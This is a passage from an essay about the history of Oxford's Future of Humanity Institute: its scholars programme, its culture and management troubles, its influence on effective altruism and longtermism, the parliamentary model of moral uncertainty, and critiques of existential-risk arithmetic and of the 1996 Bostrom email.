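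Several scholars worked on research with lasting influence. Cassidy Nelson wrote the model of biological attackers with Sandberg while she was a scholar, others helped with the COVID-19 study in *Science*, and Ough reports that two worked with Owain Evans on TruthfulQA.

In *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, the project manager collected comments from about 11 of the 19 scholars. Nearly all valued the freedom, though many also struggled with it. One called the programme the best career decision available at the time, while another warned, "Expect a fair amount of freedom, but little guidance or structure". A former mathematician was used to proofs that were either valid or not, and to a supervisor who at least supplied the theorem to prove. At the institute, this scholar could use any method from any discipline and often couldn't tell whether the work was going well. One of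 the few philosophers felt academically isolated, and another scholar thought the programme had done more for personal growth than for career or impact. The manager selected these comments while recruiting the next group, so the complaints are probably more informative than the praise.

Ten scholars left the Future of Humanity Institute's research scholars programme in autumn 2020, and *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives plans for eight of them. Three had jobs at the institute, in biosecurity, AI safety and running the programme. Two planned to start further degrees, one had a postdoctoral post in AI ethics at Oxford, and one was joining a research centre on emerging technology. The last had $200,000 to run a new organisation, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. The programme evidently led to relevant work, though people who win places on it might well have found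 such work anyway.

The institute also supported people earlier in their careers. It offered up to eight doctoral scholarships for students starting in 2019, with full funding and a desk at the institute, according to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*. The holders came from fields including law, engineering, medicine and zoology. In 2020, the institute accepted 27 of about 300 applicants for a six-week summer fellowship. It expected each fellow to produce an article or something similar, usually with a more experienced researcher as mentor. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Summer Research Fellowship* shows that the fellowship did not open for applications in 2021.

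### Was it the culture?

Former members thought the atmosphere mattered. Sandberg remembers that he often didn't reach his office in the morning because colleagues drew him into conversations about research. Some of the institute's papers look like products of such conversations. For example, a computational neuroscientist, an engineer and a philosopher wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* together. Most university departments would be unlikely to produce such a team.

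The people may have mattered more than the conditions. Nine of about 150 applicants started the scholars programme in its first round, and 10 of about 250 in its second. Bostrom published his early work on existential risk, astronomical waste, the simulation argument and observation selection effects in 2002 and 2003, before the institute existed. Jan Leike and Evans did some of their most influential work after leaving, which suggests that they did not need Littlegate House to be productive, although they may have learned something there. One member told Sandberg that success depended on "the right (rare) people and a particular intellectual culture", and that no management process could reproduce it.

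The institute also benefited from starting work on subjects early. Someone who writes one of the first serious papers on a subject is likely to name its main concepts and be cited for decades. Sandberg's chief lesson is to work on topics "before they become cool". This is partly a reason to credit the institute's culture, because a department that rewards papers in established journals gives its staff little reason to take that risk. But the early staff took it while under pressure to publish conventionally. *The Reversal Test*, the brain emulation roadmap and *Probing the Improbable* all date from 2006 to 2008, when the institute had the least freedom.

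Large donations explain the institute's growth in staff and training. In May 2020, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended about £1.3 million for hiring more scholars. The donations explain less of the intellectual output, since *Superintelligence* and most of the famous concepts came before them.

The best test of the institute's methods would be to compare its scholars with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Sandberg and Ough make no such comparison, and most of their sources either stayed a long time or remember the institute fondly. Most plausibly, Bostrom chose people well and the culture made them more adventurous and more likely to work together, but how much the culture added is unknown.

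### What poor management cost

The institute's informality worked much better with four people than with forty. Sandberg admits that it "somewhat failed" to develop a suitable structure or to delegate as it grew. When Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he made a similar criticism in a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter later reached the Faculty of Philosophy, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meaning but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

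The faculty had its own complaints. The institute's staff used Gmail instead of the official email system and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, has written that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg agrees that it put too little effort into university politics and sometimes misjudged how its messages would sound.

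The staff also had good reason to be frustrated. Getting one small grant paid into the institute's account took 308 emails, after both the funder and the university had approved it. The institute found it nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers from outside philosophy, a serious handicap for an interdisciplinary group. Every former member Ough spoke to believed that the later freezes on hiring and fundraising were meant to throttle the institute. The university did not answer his detailed questions, so its side is mostly missing.

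The research suffered. The hiring freeze ended recruitment to the scholars programme, and administrators were under heavy strain. Tanya Singh, who ran operations, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. After she left in June 2022, the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. Researchers' freedom had depended on administrators like her, and seminars and discussions dwindled.

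Relying so heavily on one director also proved dangerous. In January 2023 an email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 became public. In it he used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised, but the university suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contacting colleagues. Ough heard that it also refused to discuss the institute's future with the staff, on the grounds that this was a matter for the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist, and he returned to work.

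Senior staff had meanwhile looked for ways to save the institute. They considered appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving Oxford, but they were reluctant to give up the university's name. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

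## What did effective altruism and longtermism take from the institute?

Effective altruism began as a movement against global poverty, and the institute gave it the best-known argument for also worrying about human extinction. The movement also adopted the institute's habit of comparing causes with rough numbers. But its original aim came from the philosopher Peter Singer, and the institute was often a place where people met rather than the source of their ideas.

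### A blog and a graveyard

In November 2006 the institute started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality and the future. Its main writers were Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who had co-founded MIRI. Yudkowsky posted almost daily about mistakes in reasoning and why AI might be dangerous. In 2009 his essays became the core of a new forum, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias later became Hanson's personal blog. Ough fairly credits the institute's staff with helping to start the rationalist community that formed around LessWrong, though Yudkowsky wrote most of what that community read.

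Effective altruism reached Oxford by another route, through Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also give up the price of the coat to save a child far away. Toby Ord read this as a student and decided to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he met Will MacAskill, then a graduate student named Will Crouch, and they talked for five hours about how to give. They launched Giving What We Can that year.

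The charity's early aims had nothing to do with extinction. The Center for Global Development's podcast *Development Drums* introduced it as a society for eliminating poverty in the developing world, and introduced Ord as a philosopher at Balliol College. The institute therefore can't take credit for founding the movement, although one of the charity's founders was a colleague of Bostrom's.

### How much the choice of charity matters

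Ord's main contribution in these years was an argument about cost-effectiveness. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) compared two ways of spending $40,000 on blindness. The money could provide one guide dog in the United States or pay for operations in Africa for trachoma, an eye infection. Ord put the operations at under $20 per person cured, so more than 2,000 people would benefit. If everyone matters equally, choosing the dog wastes about 99.95 per cent of what the money could do. The example is flawed because trachoma surgery mostly prevents blindness and doesn't restore lost sight.

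Ord's wider argument used disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability, weighted by its severity. If deafness has a weight of one third, someone who is deaf for ten years and then dies five years early loses about 5 + 10 × ⅓ = 8.33 DALYs. Ord took estimates for 108 health programmes from a 2006 survey. The worst prevented the loss of 0.02 DALYs for every $1,000, the median 5 and the best 300. Moving money from the worst programme to the best would therefore do 15,000 times as much good, and moving it from the median to the best 60 times as much.

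The highest estimates in such a list are often high partly because of errors. In 2011 GiveWell, which evaluates charities, reported that spreadsheet errors in the same survey had overstated the cost-effectiveness of one deworming treatment about a hundredfold. Ord allowed for errors of that size. If the best programme were ten times worse than it looked and the worst ten times better, the gap would still be 150-fold. But few donors would choose the worst programme, so the 60-fold gap between the median and the best matters more, and a hundredfold error could eliminate it. The survey is strong evidence that programmes differ enormously, but its ranking of the top programmes is much less reliable.

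### From poverty to extinction

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between whole causes. If one health programme can be thousands of times better than another, some other cause might be far better than any health programme, and Bostrom had already proposed one in his argument about astronomical waste. The influential moral philosopher Derek Parfit had made a similar point in 1984. He thought that a war that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed 99 per cent of people, because it would also prevent all the history that might have followed. Bostrom and Sandberg were Parfit's lodgers while the institute was getting started. Ough traces longtermism to Parfit, Bostrom and John Broome, a philosopher and economist. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill cite "Astronomical Waste" in their best-known paper defending longtermism.

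The institute soon worked directly with the movement through the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating charity. The project studied which policies governments should prioritise and how they should handle new technological risks. One of its workshops, organised with Finland's foreign ministry, led to a 2017 report on diplomacy and existential risk. Sandberg says that effective altruism, in turn, taught the institute to choose topics where its own work would make the most difference.

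Giving What We Can opened its pledge to causes other than poverty in 2014. Much of the effective altruism movement's leadership had already embraced longtermism by the time the institute moved into Trajan House in 2021, sharing the building with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The shared office was therefore more a result of the shift to longtermism than a cause of it. The shift was also incomplete, since GiveWell still directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly to health programmes in poor countries.

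In the summer of 2022, staff from Trajan House were travelling to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried planned to give large sums to longtermist projects. Ough reports that Ord was one of the few who seemed reluctant to get involved. Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed that autumn, exposing a huge fraud, and the scandal damaged the reputations of both effective altruism and the institute.

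### Acting without knowing which moral theory is right

Someone who finds longtermism plausible but isn't sure of it still has to decide how much to give to each cause. Philosophers call this problem moral uncertainty. Catholic theologians discussed it in the sixteenth century, and a few modern philosophers took it up again before Bostrom and Ord did. The institute's own contribution was the parliamentary model, which Bostrom suggested in 2006.

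Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, explain it with a woman called Kira who is ordering dinner. She likes pork pie best, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She divides her credence, or degree of belief, among four moral theories, which permit different dishes:

| Theory | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Yes | No | No |
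| The welfare of vertebrates counts too | 30% | No | Yes | No |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | No | Yes | Yes |

If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pie, although she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Neither method considers how much is at stake. The human-welfare theory forbids the curry only because she would enjoy it a little less, whereas under the theory that counts all animals, the clams' suffering is serious.

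In a third method, Kira multiplies how good each option is on each theory by her credence in that theory, then adds the results, as in an expected value calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clams' suffering is worth −50 points if it counts. If her credence that it counts is 10 per cent, the linguine carries an expected loss of 5 points. She should then prefer the curry unless her extra enjoyment of the linguine is worth more than 5 points.

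But those points have to mean the same thing in every theory. In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Bostrom imagined an act that adds 5 units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2. Creating a person who is happy, but less happy than everyone else, could do this. Suppose you have credence *X* that the total is what matters, and otherwise believe in the average. If the units are equal, you should act when

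5*X* > 2(1 − *X*),

which means when *X* is above 29 per cent. If a unit of average happiness matters ten times as much, *X* must be above 80 per cent. Nothing in either theory fixes the exchange rate.

The method also lets an extreme view determine what you should do, even if you think the view is very unlikely to be true. If you think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person, then killing 10,000 insects with your car over a summer is as bad in expectation as killing a person.

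In the parliamentary model, each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to your credence in it. Kira's parliament has 100 members, split 40, 30, 10 and 20. The delegates bargain and then vote. They believe that an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of winning, so even the largest group has a reason to make deals with the smallest. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the choice isn't left to luck. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win. Kira never has to compare points across theories, and a theory gains no extra seats by assigning extremely high stakes to every choice.

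One problem with the model is that the parliament's choices can form a cycle. If three equally likely theories rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Settling every decision of a lifetime in one session would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replaced the delegates with a standard formula from bargaining theory. The formula depends on what happens if the theories fail to agree, and it is not obvious what that would be when the parties are imaginary. They tentatively concluded that their version was worse than at least one way of maximising expected value across theories. Bostrom had called the parliament a kind of metaphor in 2009, which still seems about right.

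### Trading with people who disagree

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) applied similar ideas to disagreements between people. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out. If both give to Oxfam instead, each thinks the world is better off.

The deal can work even if each donor thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other side. Rebecca would then value the two original gifts at a net $500 for gun rights. Since the deal would give Oxfam $2,000, she should accept it if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights.

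Rebecca and Christopher can both be certain of their views, so moral trade doesn't require moral uncertainty, although Sandberg describes it as a use of it. It does require trust, because Christopher has to believe that Rebecca would otherwise have given the $1,000 to her side. If such deals became common, people would have a reason to claim they were planning donations they never meant to make.

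### A narrow field

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They objected that the standard definition of existential risk builds in a contested ideal. Under that definition, a future in which humanity survives contentedly but never develops advanced technology can count as an existential catastrophe because it falls short of humanity's potential, though most people would not call it one. Cremer and Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group, dependent on a few like-minded funders, was deciding which risks everyone should run. They feared that the group's arguments could justify extreme measures, such as the surveillance Bostrom discussed in his paper on the vulnerable world. They wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from longtermist ethics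 and to give the public more say.

One reply is that people don't need longtermism to want to avoid extinction. Bostrom's figures showed that preventing it would be very valuable even if only people already alive counted. Another reply is that voters may neglect future generations, who can't vote. These replies address the ethical criticism better than the one about funding. From 2017 the institute depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose founders were inspired by effective altruism, so the institute's researchers had a reason not to offend that donor, whether or not any of them held back.

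Cremer also told Ough that much of the institute's research was of low quality, and that dividing risk into separate categories such as AI and pandemics was a mistake. She would rather study the institutions and incentives that raise many risks together. For example, factory farming makes new diseases more likely because farmers keep the profits while everyone shares the danger. According to Ough, the institute's usual answer was that looking for such causes is worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small group. That answer is a reasonable defence of one institute's choice of work, but a poor one for a whole field that makes the same choice.

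### Mistakes in the arithmetic

David Thorstad accepts more of the longtermists' framework but disputes their calculations. His paper *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) examines estimates including Bostrom's of the value of cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

That estimate assumes a future of a billion years, or 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century can't be higher than about 1 in 540,000. A reduction in risk that sounds tiny is therefore very large if it has to cover the whole period. Thorstad's second complaint, which also applies to the astronomical waste argument, is that lowering the risk this century achieves much less if later centuries are dangerous too. The third is that such estimates assume a large and stable population, while birth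 rates are falling in most of the world. If women had 1.5 children each on average, 8 billion people would become about 1 billion in six generations.

Defenders reply that the danger may be temporary. This matters a great deal, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the risk this century is Ord's 1 in 6, and somebody lowers it by one percentage point:

| Risk in later centuries | Later centuries expected if humanity survives this one | Gain from the one-point cut |
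|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 for ever | 5 | 5 years |
| 1 in 6 for another 20 centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 266 | 266 years |
| 1 in 10,000 from the next century | 10,000 | 10,000 years |

Longtermists who want astronomical figures need risk to fall roughly as it does in the last row, and Thorstad doubts that they have shown why it should fall so far or so soon. For example, settling other planets would not protect people from a hostile superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence might protect them, but that is a prediction about a technology nobody has built. Five extra years for all of humanity would still be a huge benefit, so his objection leaves a strong case for reducing extinction risk, but it removes the reason for thinking that doing so must outweigh everything else.

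### Eugenics and the 1996 email

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a former longtermist, make a more hostile argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a vision of a superior future humanity. They trace this vision to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it now drives the race to build powerful AI. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society.

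Torres had also found the email that led to Bostrom's suspension. Bostrom sent it in 1996, aged 23, during a discussion of offensive ways of speaking on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. He wrote that he liked blunt statements and gave as an example the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people, which he said he believed. He added that he did not dislike black people, but that most listeners would hear the sentence as hatred, and he used a racial slur to show what they would hear. By his account, he apologised within a day.

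When Bostrom learned in January 2023 that the email was about to become public, he released it himself with a new apology. He called the email "disgusting" and completely repudiated it. He wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in ability, but that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Critics thought he should have rejected outright the idea that they do, and a former colleague told Ough that the apology was "insensitive". The Centre for Effective Altruism publicly condemned his words. The university cleared him that August and accepted that the apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him that the email played no part in the decision to close the institute.

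The email shows what Bostrom was willing to write, and apparently believed, at 23. It is much weaker evidence about longtermism, since the arguments of Parfit and Broome contain no claims about race. Effective altruism's first large cause was the health of people in poor countries, many of them in Africa. The seven movements also disagree about AI, which some of their members want to build quickly and others want to stop. Still, the connection Gebru and Torres drew with eugenics has some basis. The institute's first major subject was human enhancement, and a 2002 paper by Bostrom included among possible existential risks a decline in intelligence caused by less able people having more children, although he thought genetic technology would probably arrive before it mattered. Defenders of enhancement have answers to concerns about coercion and choice, but the field's history means they have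 to keep giving them.

### Longtermism after the institute

Longtermist research continued after 2024, but more of it now takes place outside the university. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional Oxford group that Greaves founded to study such questions, closed in 2025, a year after Bostrom's institute. MacAskill now works at Forethought, which is based in Oxford but independent of the university.

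Thorstad, Greaves and Jacob Barrett edited *Essays on Longtermism*, a large academic collection published in 2025, so one of the view's main critics helped to choose its contents. In his chapter, Ord treats the value of humanity's future as a curve over time and asks how people could change its shape. Speeding up all progress by a year moves the curve a year earlier. If humanity also ends a year earlier, perhaps because dangerous inventions arrive sooner too, the area under the curve, which is the total value, stays the same. Ord's analysis agrees with Bostrom's early conclusion that safety matters more than speed, and gives a more precise reason for it.

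Fin Moorhouse, another former member of the institute, wrote three papers with MacAskill in 2025, according to his staff page at Forethought. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that people should prepare for other challenges besides misaligned AI, such as how to treat digital minds. Much of this comes from *Superintelligence* and the institute's later work. But *No Easy Eutopia* departs from Bostrom's maxipok rule. It argues that survival is far from enough, because a civilisation could lose most of the value of its future through a single moral mistake, such as ignoring the suffering of digital minds.

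The third paper, *Convergence and Compromise*, applies Ord's idea of moral trade to the whole of space. It examines whether people who never agree about morality could still reach a very good future by bargaining. One group might want galaxies full of happy minds while another cares mainly about nature on Earth, and both could get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about threats. A group that wanted more resources could threaten to create what others most wanted to prevent, and such threats might destroy much of the gains from trade.
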